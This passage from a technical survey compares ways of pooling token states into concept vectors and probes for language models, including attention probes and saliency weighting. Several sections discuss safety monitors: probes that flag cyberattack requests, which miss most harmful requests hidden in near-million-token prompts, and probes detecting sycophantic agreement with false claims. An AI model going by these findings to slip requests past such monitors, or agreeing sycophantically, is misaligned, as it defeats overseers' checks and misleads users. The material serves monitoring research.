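Some researchers still use attention as a partial explanation and test it by removing parts of the input. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a court case with a model that assigns attention scores to the sentences of the case. Following Wiegreffe and Pinter, the paper treats these scores as one possible explanation, then checks how the predictions change without the highest-scoring sentences.

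*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also uses the effects of removing text as training data, fitting a coefficient for each attention head to predict them. This method can ignore heads whose attention is unrelated to the output, whereas a plain average weights all heads equally.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows the difference. A model with two attention heads answers a question about three sentences. For each sentence, the last column shows how much the answer's score drops when we remove that sentence alone.

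| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 1.4 |

The plain average ranks the first sentence above the second and just below the third, although removing the first has the smallest effect. Giving head 1 a coefficient of 0 and head 2 a coefficient of 2 predicts all three effects exactly. Zhang and colleagues selected heads, which is a simpler version in which every coefficient is either 0 or the same positive number.

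The fit is much harder for a real model. With 1,024 heads, an ordinary regression needs at least 1,024 measured removals to determine the coefficients, and in practice many more. Swapping the coefficients of heads with similar attention patterns can leave the predictions almost unchanged, so a single coefficient is weak evidence of what its head does. A fair test has to compare the predictions with the effects of removals not used in the fit.

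Pooling weights based on such scores would favour text that influences the chosen output. As with selected heads, weights fitted on factual questions may therefore be of little use for finding hedging or politeness.

### Influence on the output and presence of the concept

Even a perfect measure of influence might not identify the tokens that carry a concept. Let u be the direction that determines the output score and v the concept vector. Removing a state from the pooled vector changes the output according to the state's score along u, whereas a good pooling weight depends on the state's score along v. If u and v are at right angles, a token's influence does not indicate its concept score.

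Suppose a review reads "The film from 1994 was dull." If we ask the model when the film came out, "1994" has the most influence on the answer and "dull" may have none. If we ask whether the reviewer liked the film, "dull" or the full stop after it should matter most. Weights from the second question are much more likely to be high on the tokens that carry sentiment.

Even when the output depends on the concept, influence can also miss tokens that carry it. If a review makes the same complaint in four sentences, the model may give the same answer after we remove any one of them, so each appears to have no influence even though it expresses the negative opinion. Serrano and Smith suggest such redundancy as one reason why removing the most attended state rarely changed the label. Pooling should combine all four sentences, because averaging their states reduces noise. But a method that scores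 each token by the effect of removing it alone would give them almost no weight.

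## Token weights from gradients and other saliency scores

A saliency score estimates how much a token influences one number the model computes. The first step is to choose that number, and different choices can give entirely different weights.

### Choosing the output

Call the chosen number f. Researchers have used at least three kinds of output.

- **The next-token score.** *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the log-probability of the model's next token. This needs no labels, but the next word after a film review may have little to do with sentiment. After a question about whether the reviewer liked the film, f can be the score of "Yes" minus that of "No".
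- **A classifier's output.** *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) scores the token states at each layer by their effect on a classifier's score for a class. This ties f to a labelled concept.
- **A concept score.** Here f is the dot product of a concept vector with a hidden state or a pooled vector.

*Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the gradient for a single completion reflects the completion's wording as well as the concept. It therefore contrasts two completions of the same prompt, one with the concept and one without, and averages the gradients over many prompts. The method weights training examples for steering, but the same contrast could serve as f for token weights.

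The table lists five ways to compute a score once f is fixed, with their cost for a passage of 400 tokens.

| Method | Model passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | Saturation, no sign |
| Input times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Saturation |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | Choice of baseline |
| Occlusion | 401 forward | Unnatural inputs |
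| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | Depends on how the code orders the computation |

### Gradient norm and input times gradient

The gradient g_i is a vector of the rates at which f changes with each entry of h_i. Its length, ‖g_i‖, is the gradient norm. A small change Δ to the state changes f by about g_i · Δ, which is at most ‖g_i‖ × ‖Δ‖. A large norm therefore means that f is sensitive to the token's state, but it does not show whether the state currently raises or lowers f.

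Input times gradient is the dot product g_i · h_i. If f were linear, this would be the amount by which f falls when h_i is replaced with zeros. Some papers, such as *GlobEnc* (2022), instead multiply each entry of h_i by its gradient and take the length of the resulting vector. With h_i = (3, −2) and g_i = (1, 1), the products are 3 and −2. The dot product is 1, but the length is about 3.6 because squaring the products keeps them from cancelling.

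Methods for explaining predictions often use gradients with respect to the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. For pooling, it makes more sense to use gradients with respect to the states that will receive the weights.

Both scores fail when f has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

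Normalisation causes a similar problem for input times gradient. Transformer layers rescale each state before using it, so a state's length has no effect on what the next attention step receives. Suppose h_i = (3, 4), the layer divides it by its length of 5, and f is the first entry of the result, 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the score, which is the gradient's dot product with (3, 4), is 0. A real model also passes the state around each layer unchanged, so the score is rarely 0, but it can still understate a token's influence.

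### When every token has the same gradient

Suppose we train a linear probe on uniform averages and use its output to find better weights for the same states. With probe direction u and a constant b,

f = u · (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T)/T + b.

The gradient with respect to h_i is u/T for every token, so weights based on the gradient norm are uniform and give mean pooling again. Input times gradient gives (u · h_i)/T, which is the token's concept score along u divided by T. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same value, as does the drop in score from replacing h_i with zeros.

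If a classifier sees only the average of the token states, the gradient norm is the same for every token, however complicated the classifier is, because a small change to any state has the same effect as the same change to any other.

Input times gradient does give unequal weights here, but they contain no information beyond the concept scores, so they help only when a concept token already stands out. In the earlier example, four of 400 tokens have scores shifted up by one standard deviation of the noise. Setting negative scores to zero and using the rest as weights gives a separation of about 0.21, compared with 0.20 for uniform averaging. If one token has the whole shift of four standard deviations, the separation rises to about 1.1, out of a possible 4.0.

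The weights also depend on the choice of zero point. If the token scores average around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the weights are nearly uniform. Subtracting the average state from every h_i before scoring would make them much more uneven.

For saliency to add information, f must depend on the states through further layers. Take "Dull film ." again, and let f be the concept score of the full stop after one more attention step, in which it gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to the three tokens. To keep the example simple, suppose that the value vectors equal the hidden states and the attention weights stay fixed. Then

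f = u · (0.67 h_1 + 0.24 h_2 + 1.09 h_3),

because the layer adds the head's output to the full stop's own state. The gradient norms are now in the ratio 0.67 to 0.24 to 1.09. They differ between tokens because the later layer uses the tokens differently.

The full stop ranks first partly because its state has a direct path to the output, which may also favour the last token in real models. If f depended only on the last token's state at the layer being pooled, every other token would have a gradient of zero.

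### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues address saturation by averaging gradients along a path instead of taking one at the end. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline b, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual states. The score of token i is

(h_i − b_i) · (average gradient for token i along the path).

In the levelling-off example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores of all tokens add up to f at the actual states minus f at the baseline.

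*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites a finding that 20 to 300 steps approximate the path average to within 5%, and calls the choice of baseline an open question. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding as the baseline. The choice matters because a token whose state equals the baseline scores zero, whatever the model does with that token.

Scoring hidden states instead of inputs also requires choosing a path. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) moves the inputs from the baseline to the text and follows the resulting hidden states. One can also draw a straight line between two sets of hidden states, but it may pass through states that the model never produces.

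### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one token at a time and records the change in the output:

score of token i = f(passage) − f(passage without token i).

It requires no gradients, and saturation at the actual input is less of a problem because the change is large. Replacing hidden states takes less compute than the table indicates, since replacing a state at layer 16 requires rerunning only the layers above it.

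"Removing" a token can mean deleting it, preventing other tokens from attending to it, or replacing its state with zeros or an average. Each can create an input unlike the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues see the same problem in tests that alter images.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of f and distributes it backwards through the model, one layer at a time. In a linear layer, each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they get 6 and 2. If they contributed 3 and −2, they get 24 and −16, so contributions that nearly cancel can produce very large scores. A small constant in the denominator limits this.

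Relevance passes unchanged through a nonlinear function that acts on one number at a time. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations for transformers used the rules only inside attention and left out the feed-forward blocks.

Attention is harder because it multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP (2024) assigns half the relevance to each, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The older CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the efficient version of AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient, which explains why it takes little compute.

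*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting relevance equally makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. Its example is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The table also includes scores from the gradient methods, with a baseline of zero for integrated gradients.

| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
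| Gradient | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Input times gradient | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Occlusion (set to 0) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| LRP, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

For a product of three factors, input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion all give each factor a third of the weight once the scores are normalized to sum to one. The gradient alone gives the most weight to the smallest factor, and the weights from LRP depend on how the product is bracketed.

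You et al. saw the same thing in a small softmax-free attention model they trained to recognise handwritten digits. Two versions of the model had the same weights and outputs but multiplied their matrices in different orders, and their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

They then compared several methods with occlusion in BERT models trained on film reviews. They removed tokens cumulatively, once from least to most relevant and once in the opposite order. The "gap" in the table is the difference in the model's output between the two orders, so a larger gap means a better ranking.

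| Method | Correlation with occlusion, Stanford | Gap, Stanford | Correlation with occlusion, IMDb | Gap, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees with occlusion much better than AttnLRP does on the short Stanford reviews, but only slightly better on IMDb. You et al. use occlusion as the reference, but both LRP methods have more than twice occlusion's gap on IMDb. One explanation is that long reviews repeat their verdict, which occlusion misses because it removes a single token at a time. A low correlation with occlusion is therefore weak evidence against a method. Integrated gradients did badly on both measures, so its mathematical guarantees did not make it reliable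 here.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP rules lose the relevance that belongs to a token's position, and they add rules for it. This can improve an explanation of the prediction, but the position's relevance is not clearly a reason to give the token's state more weight. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that the software records while running the model, so the method isn't tied to one architecture.

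### Leaking the label into the weights

*GlobEnc* explains the model's score for the true class. This is reasonable for finding which words led to a correct prediction. It is a serious error in pooling for concept detection, because the weights then depend on the true class, which the pooled vector is supposed to predict.

Suppose the classifier's score for "concept present" is the average of the tokens' concept scores, and its score for "concept absent" is minus that average. Input times gradient then gives more weight to tokens with high concept scores in passages labelled positive, and to tokens with low concept scores in passages labelled negative.

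Suppose we have 400-token passages that contain only noise, and we label them at random. If we set negative saliency scores to zero and normalise the rest, the pooled concept score averages 1.25 standard deviations for "positive" passages and −1.25 for "negative" ones, and varies by only about 0.07 within each group. The AUROC is essentially 1 even though the labels are random.

Explaining the predicted class instead avoids using the label but has a similar effect, because the weights exaggerate the classifier's prediction whether or not it is correct. It is safer to explain the same output, such as the score for "concept present", in every passage, including those without the concept. The classifier should also be trained on different passages from those used for testing, since it could otherwise have memorised their labels.

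In this two-class example, gradient norms and absolute values would not leak the label, because changing the sign of f does not affect them. They could leak it if there were several classes, each with its own direction.

### Turning signed scores into weights

Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP can all give negative scores. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) normalises its scores to sum to 1, which works well for gradient norms because they cannot be negative. Dividing signed scores by their sum can produce very large weights when the scores nearly cancel. For example, the scores 2, −1.9 and 0.1 add up to 0.2, so they become 10, −9.5 and 0.5.

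These weights sum to 1, but their squares sum to 190.5, so if the tokens have independent noise, the pooled vector has almost 14 times the noise of a single token. A slight change in one score can also reverse the weights. If −1.9 became −2.2, the scores would sum to −0.1 and every weight would change sign.

The table compares three repairs. In the last column, the saliency scores are also the tokens' concept scores.

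| Method | Weights | Effective number of tokens | Pooled concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum | 10, −9.5, 0.5 | 0.005 | 38.1 |
| Absolute values | 0.50, 0.475, 0.025 | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 0.95, 0, 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.91 |
| Softmax | 0.85, 0.02, 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| Uniform, for comparison | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 0.07 |

Taking absolute values keeps every influential token, including those that count against the concept. In the example, the first two tokens get nearly equal weights and almost cancel. Absolute values would suit a concept such as "contains an opinion", where praise and criticism both count, better than one such as "positive opinion".

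Setting negative scores to zero keeps only the evidence for the concept. It also raises the pooled score of passages without the concept, because noise alone produces some positive scores. A higher pooled score is therefore not in itself an improvement. If all the scores are negative, every weight becomes zero and the method needs a fallback, such as uniform weights.

Token weights also depend on whether negative values are removed before or after summing. Bakish and colleagues remove the negative entries from each token's relevance vector, then sum the rest. A token with entries of 5 and −6 therefore gets a score of 5. If they summed first, the total would be −1 and the token's weight would be zero.

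A softmax always gives positive weights, but they depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing the three scores by 10 changes the weights to 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, while multiplying them by 10 puts nearly all the weight on the first token. Gradients differ greatly in size between models and layers, so a softmax needs a scale chosen on separate data. Setting negative scores to zero avoids this choice and seems the better default when f measures the presence of a single concept.

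### Gradient scores as concept detectors

*AxBench* tested two gradient methods on 500 concepts, each with 144 training and about 72 test examples. Some negative test examples were made hard by using a concept-related word in a different sense. For each concept, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the last token's state in the model's last layer, then computed the gradient of its output with respect to the token states at an earlier layer. These gradients pass through further layers, so the same-layer problem does not arise.

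The table shows the average AUROC for each layer.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 | 0.426 |
| "Input times gradient" | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 | 0.246 |

An AUROC of 0.246 is well below the chance level of 0.5. Passages without the concept scored higher than passages with it about 75% of the time, so reversing the scores would have given an AUROC of 0.754.

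The implementation may explain part of this. As the paper describes it, the method labelled "input times gradient" sums the absolute gradients of each state without multiplying by the state, so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. If the classifier is more certain about clear positives than about hard negatives, its output may be flatter for the positives, which would make their gradients smaller. Wu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

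This version of integrated gradients also has weaknesses. Its baseline is the input embedding of a single space, although the states come from layers 10 to 31 and may look very different from input embeddings. It uses 50 steps for the smaller model but apparently only 5 for the larger one, below the usual 20 to 300. Taking absolute values discards the signs, so the scores no longer add up to a change in f.

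The *AxBench* results are a poor guide to saliency-weighted pooling. *AxBench* reduces the token scores to one number per passage, described as the maximum in one part of the paper and the mean in another, and compares that number across passages. Pooling would normalise the scores within each passage and use them to average the hidden states. Multiplying all of a passage's gradients by ten would greatly change its *AxBench* detection score but leave its pooling weights the same.

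Few studies appear to have directly tested saliency as a source of pooling weights for concept vectors. Agarwal includes input times gradient only as a reference and does not rank it.

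## Training a probe to learn its own token weights

Attention weights and saliency scores come from models that were trained for another purpose, usually to predict the next word. If passages are labelled as having the concept or not, the token weights can be trained directly on those labels. An attention probe learns from the labels how much weight to give each token and what to read from the tokens' representations, while the language model stays fixed.

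### How an attention probe works

An attention probe with one head has two trained vectors, a query q and a value vector v, and a constant b. Each vector is as long as a hidden state. The probe works in three steps.

1. Score every token: s_i = q · h_i.
2. Turn the scores into weights with a softmax: w_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_T)).
3. Pool the states and read the result: z = w_1 h_1 + … + w_T h_T and f = v · z + b.

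A logistic function then turns f into a probability, and training adjusts q, v and b together. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 8,193 parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the plain average.

Suppose the tokens "Dull", "film" and "." have the hidden states (2, 3), (0, −1) and (1, 1), and the label is "negative review". Let q = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and b = −1.5.

| Token | Score q · h_i | Weight | Concept score v · h_i |
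|---|---|---|---|
| "Dull" | 2 | 0.665 | 3 |
| "film" | 0 | 0.090 | −1 |
| Full stop | 1 | 0.245 | 1 |

The pooled vector is (1.575, 2.15), so f = 2.15 − 1.5 = 0.65, which gives a 66% probability that the review is negative. If q is zero, all three scores are zero and each token gets a weight of 1/3. The pooled vector is the plain average, (1, 1), and the probability falls to 38%. An attention probe with a zero query is therefore a linear probe on the uniform average.

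The gradient shows what moves the query. With respect to q, the gradient of f is the sum over all tokens of

w_i × (v · h_i − v · z) × h_i.

In a positive passage, training moves the query towards states whose concept score is above the passage's average and away from those below it. In the example with a zero query, the gradient is (1.33, 2.67), and a step of a tenth of that size changes the weights from a third each to 0.56, 0.15 and 0.29. Negative passages move the query the opposite way, so the two effects cancel unless the concept makes some tokens stand out from the rest of their passage. When a diffuse concept shifts every token equally, training initially leaves the query at zero.

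### Learned weights and the model's own attention

The formula resembles an attention head inside the model, but a head computes a separate set of weights for each token that attends. The probe gives each token a single weight, and training adjusts these weights to predict the label. The probe has no causal mask, so its weights don't have the position bias found in attention received.

Attention sinks can still cause trouble, because the score q · h_i depends on the length of the state. The sink in LLaMA2-13B has a state of length about 1,490. If the query has a component of 0.01 along that state's direction, the sink's score rises by about 15 and its weight relative to the other tokens is multiplied by about 3 million. A component of −0.01 would reduce the sink's weight to almost zero. Normalising the states before scoring them, or dropping the first token, makes training less sensitive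 to such small differences in the query.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes several probes for image models that normalise in this way. It also shows that a probe with a trained query doesn't need the separate key matrix of an ordinary attention head. The product of the key matrix and the query is a vector in the space of hidden states, so the probe can learn that vector directly. For states of 768 numbers and eight queries, this takes 6,144 parameters instead of about 590,000, and the probe can still produce exactly the same token weights.

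### More than one head

A probe with H heads has a query and a value vector for each, and adds up their outputs:

f = v_1 · z_1 + … + v_H · z_H + b,

where z_1 is the states pooled with the first head's weights, and so on. Separate heads can pick out different kinds of evidence, such as insults and sarcasm. They should also help when there are many classes, since a single head has to use the same token weights for all of them. The cost is that the probe no longer has one set of token weights or one pooled vector. Someone who wants a concept vector for steering will find one head simpler, because its v is already a direction in the space of hidden states.

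The single-head version for language models comes from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who used it in a minor part of a study of sparse autoencoders. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) then used it to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's actions could have serious consequences. Their attention probe did at least as well as other ways of combining tokens, while last-token probes did worst.

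EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, extended the probe to several heads in 2025 and added a learned position term, which raises or lowers a token's score in proportion to its place in the text. It tested the probe on hidden states from two small Gemma models. The datasets included 11 from the MOSAIC project, which cover tasks such as recognising jailbreaks, news topics and customers' banking questions, and others from an earlier study, Neurons In A Haystack.

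| Comparison | MOSAIC | Neurons In A Haystack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or last-token probe | Mean usually better | Last token usually better |
| One attention head or mean | Mixed | Attention better |
| Eight attention heads or mean | Attention mostly better | Not reported |
| Eight attention heads or last token | Not reported | No clear winner |

Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. Part of the gap between attention and mean probes depends on the training procedure, because mean probes did better with the LBFGS optimiser than with AdamW, which was used to train the attention probes. Attention probes with eight heads always beat mean probes trained with AdamW and usually beat those trained with LBFGS. Attention probes with one head gave mixed results even against mean probes trained with AdamW.

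The failure to beat last-token probes on Neurons In A Haystack is more surprising, because the position term lets an attention probe act as a last-token probe. If each token's score is 4.6 higher than the previous token's, the last token gets 99% of the weight. The probe could therefore express a good solution, but 500 training steps did not reliably find it. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to the better of the two simple rules on each dataset. This is still useful when nobody knows in advance which rule will be better.

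Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. To detect high-stakes conversations, they trained probes on short synthetic prompts and tested them on real conversations. On test prompts like those used in training, learned attention had a slightly higher AUROC than uniform averaging, at 0.996 against 0.993. On the real conversations, learned attention scored lower than averaging, at 0.755 against 0.774, and the last token scored about 0.69.

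The probes ranked differently on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The replies all follow a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and only the ending shows whether the model agrees. Two last-token probes reached 0.976 and 0.975, learned attention reached 0.974, and the two mean probes scored lowest. Averaging weakens the signal from the decisive word by mixing it with the template words, as the separation formula predicts for a sparse concept.

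The attention probe's value vector was also the best of three directions for steering the model's judgement about sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio asked the model whether a candid reply about arithmetic was sycophantic. Steering along the value vector, at a strength of twice the average difference between the classes, moved the model's answer 77% of the way towards its answer for sycophantic replies. However, steering along the same vector barely changed how sycophantic the model's own replies were, as rated by another language model. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with the last-token directions, which had been the best detectors.

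### Long inputs

The softmax gives an attention probe its advantage on sparse concepts, but the weight it gives a token also depends on how many other tokens the prompt contains. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 5 higher than every other token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request receives 94% of the weight. If the same request appears in 900,000 tokens of harmless code, it receives 1.6%. Uniform averaging would give it 10% and 0.01%, so learned weights still help, but perhaps not enough to detect the request in the longer prompt.

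This happened in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most probes on short prompts and also used short prompts to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. They then tested the probes on harmful requests inserted into collections of code, some close to a million tokens long. The false alarms in the table are for long prompts without a harmful request.

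| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, uniform average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, highest token per head in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
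| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

In these results, the attention probe missed most attacks in long prompts and raised no false alarms. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the paper attributes the probe's problem on long prompts to false alarms. Taking the highest-scoring token for each head removes the dilution but causes false alarms, because a few of the 900,000 harmless tokens will score high by chance.

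As a compromise, the windowed version computes a weighted average of the token scores in every run of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. The weights are the attention weights, rescaled to sum to 1 within each window. Tokens outside a window have no effect on its average, and a single accidental high score counts for less unless its attention weight is also high.

The ordinary attention probe worked about as well on long prompts when it was trained on them, but that training took 22 times as much compute. The comparison between attention and the linear average is less controlled than the one between attention rules, because the attention probes first pass each state through a small neural network and the linear ones don't. The thresholds came from short prompts, so the miss rates also reflect how far scores drift with length. The probes may have ranked long prompts better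 than the miss rates suggest.

Dilution on this scale isn't a concern for passages of 300 to 500 tokens, but it matters when someone trains a probe on paragraphs and applies it to whole documents.

### Rare positives

Learning the weights also requires enough training data. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, report a case where a plain average did better than learned weights. They wanted probes that work on several language models, whose hidden states aren't directly comparable, so they described each state by its angles to the states of 600 reference examples, called anchors. The probes were trained to predict whether a separate safety model would judge a completion unsafe, and each dataset had 600 training prompts.

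In Bakker and Louizos's experiments, a one-head attention probe was consistently worse than a linear probe on the averaged token representations. This held on both datasets, whether the probe was tested on the same model or a different one. They suspected that the shortage of unsafe completions was the cause. A probe can achieve a reasonable loss by doing well on the majority class, and an attention probe must also learn which tokens to pool. If evidence for the rare class seldom appears, the query gets little training signal for finding it.

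Suppose a probe starts by predicting the overall share of positives, p, for every passage. Each positive passage then has an error of 1 − p, so the positives' total contribution to the query's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half the passages are positive and 0.0475 when 5% are. The number of positive examples probably matters more than the size of the gradient, which optimisers such as AdamW partly correct for. With 600 passages and 5% positives, the query would have only 30 positive examples from which to learn which tokens matter.

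Giving the rare class more weight in training helped the attention probe substantially but did not help the linear probes overall, which supports the explanation. The attention probe still did worse than the linear probes, and stronger regularisation didn't close the gap. On one dataset, the attention probe came close to the linear probe on short completions but did much worse on long ones.

Rare positives can't be the whole explanation, because attention and averaging performed about equally on the same task when the probe used ordinary hidden states instead of angles to anchors. The poor result came from combining learned weights with anchor-based features, so it is weaker evidence against attention probes in general. But it does show that training an extra query vector can make a probe worse, even though setting that vector to zero would reproduce averaging.

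### Covariance pooling and gates

Some probes use neither a plain average nor a softmax over tokens. Covariance pooling records which features occur together in the same token. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) gives an example from genetics, where a protein may bind to an RNA molecule only if a certain sequence is in a loop. Suppose one number in each state marks the sequence and another marks the loop. A molecule with the states (1, 1) and (0, 0) has both features in the same place, while one with (1, 0) and (0, 1) has them in different places. Both molecules' states average to (0.5, 0.5), so no probe on the average can distinguish them. The average product of the two numbers is 0.5 for the first molecule and 0 for the second.

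A full table of such products would have 16.8 million entries for states of 4,096 numbers. The method therefore first projects each state to two short vectors with trained matrices L and R, each with k columns, and averages their products:

C = (1/T) × (XL)ᵀ(XR),

where X has one hidden state per row. C has only k² entries, which a linear layer reads.

Because that layer is linear, the probe's output is also a uniform average over tokens of a score that is quadratic in the hidden state. In the simplest case, the score of token i is (q · h_i)(v · h_i). The first factor acts like an attention weight for the second, except that it can be negative and isn't normalized across tokens. Covariance pooling therefore resembles an attention probe, but it has no single direction v to add to hidden states for steering.

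In small experiments on genetic data, Goodfire's researchers improved one prediction score by 53% and another by 8% over uniform averaging. They suggest that the method avoids the overfitting that attention-based pooling is prone to when data are scarce, but they didn't test it against an attention probe.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared attention and covariance probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They trained the probes on the hidden states of language models that forecast events, to predict whether a forecast would turn out correct. In their main model, an 8-billion-parameter forecaster, both kinds of probe ranked forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident. The covariance probe they chose had an average gap of 0.044 between its predicted probability and the actual share of correct forecasts.

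The best probe differed for two other models. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a covariance probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.790, although the researchers preferred a well-calibrated mean probe with 0.768. For GLM-4.5-Air, they reported an attention probe with 0.783. These differences are small, and each probe came from a search over layers, so they don't establish a general ranking of probe types. Overconfidence is easier to fix than poor ranking, because rescaling the probabilities on separate data corrects much of it without changing the AUROC, the token weights or the direction of v.

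A gate can weight layers as well as tokens. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) pool the tokens within each layer and then pool the layers, using the same kind of rule both times. They compare three pooling rules on toxic prompt detection. Direct pooling takes the mean or maximum. The scoring gate learns a weight for each token and layer. The third rule changes the states with a trained self-attention step before pooling them. The table shows F1 as a percentage.

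| Language model | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |

The scoring gate beat direct pooling on all three models, but the gain may come from weighting layers, tokens or both. The self-attention version has up to 35 million parameters, compared with about 100,000 for the gate. It also does much more than choose weights.

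The gate's formula limits how selective it can be. A tanh function keeps each score between −1 and 1, so no token can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In a passage of 400 tokens, a single token can receive at most 1.8% of the weight. Even so, weighting the four concept tokens in the earlier example 7.4 times as much as the rest would raise the separation from 0.20 to 1.19, out of a possible 2.0.

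Choosing among layers does not always help. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) used learned attention to pool tokens in a model that labels emotions in short comments. Combining several layers gave an average F1 of 0.459, the same as using the final layer alone. But the language model was trained along with the concept layers, so training could move useful information into the final layer, which can't happen when the model is frozen.

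### Whether the learned weights locate the concept

An attention probe is trained on labels that mark whether a passage contains the concept, but not where it appears. The learned weights show which states helped to separate the training passages. Those states can come from tokens that express the concept, tokens that express something correlated with it, or a later token that stores a summary.

EleutherAI found that a one-head probe trained on short biographies attended to gender-related words. A reader would mark the same words if the label were the person's gender. But if the label is the person's profession, the probe has learned a statistical shortcut, and its pooled vector will partly represent gender. Readers therefore need to know the label to judge whether the weights in a heatmap are appropriate.

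In one example from Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, learned attention puts 0.38 of its weight on the word that repeats the user's claim, which is the decisive word in the template. But honest agreement with a true claim also repeats the user's answer, and they did not check whether their probes distinguished sycophancy from honest agreement. The high weight may therefore mark where a reply agrees with the user, which is only part of what makes it sycophantic.

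EleutherAI also measured how widely the probes spread their weights. They computed the entropy of each head's weights, −(w_1 log w_1 + … + w_T log w_T), and divided it by its value for uniform weights. The ratio is 1 for a plain average and 0 when one token has all the weight. The ratio varied greatly between datasets and generally rose with the number of heads. This rise may occur because the queries start at zero, which makes the weights uniform at first, and heads that contribute little to the prediction may stay near uniform.

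The ratio can be high even when one token dominates. In the earlier example where one of 400 tokens has half the weight, the ratio is 0.62, which looks fairly even, although the effective number of tokens is only 4. Neither measure depends on which tokens have the weight.

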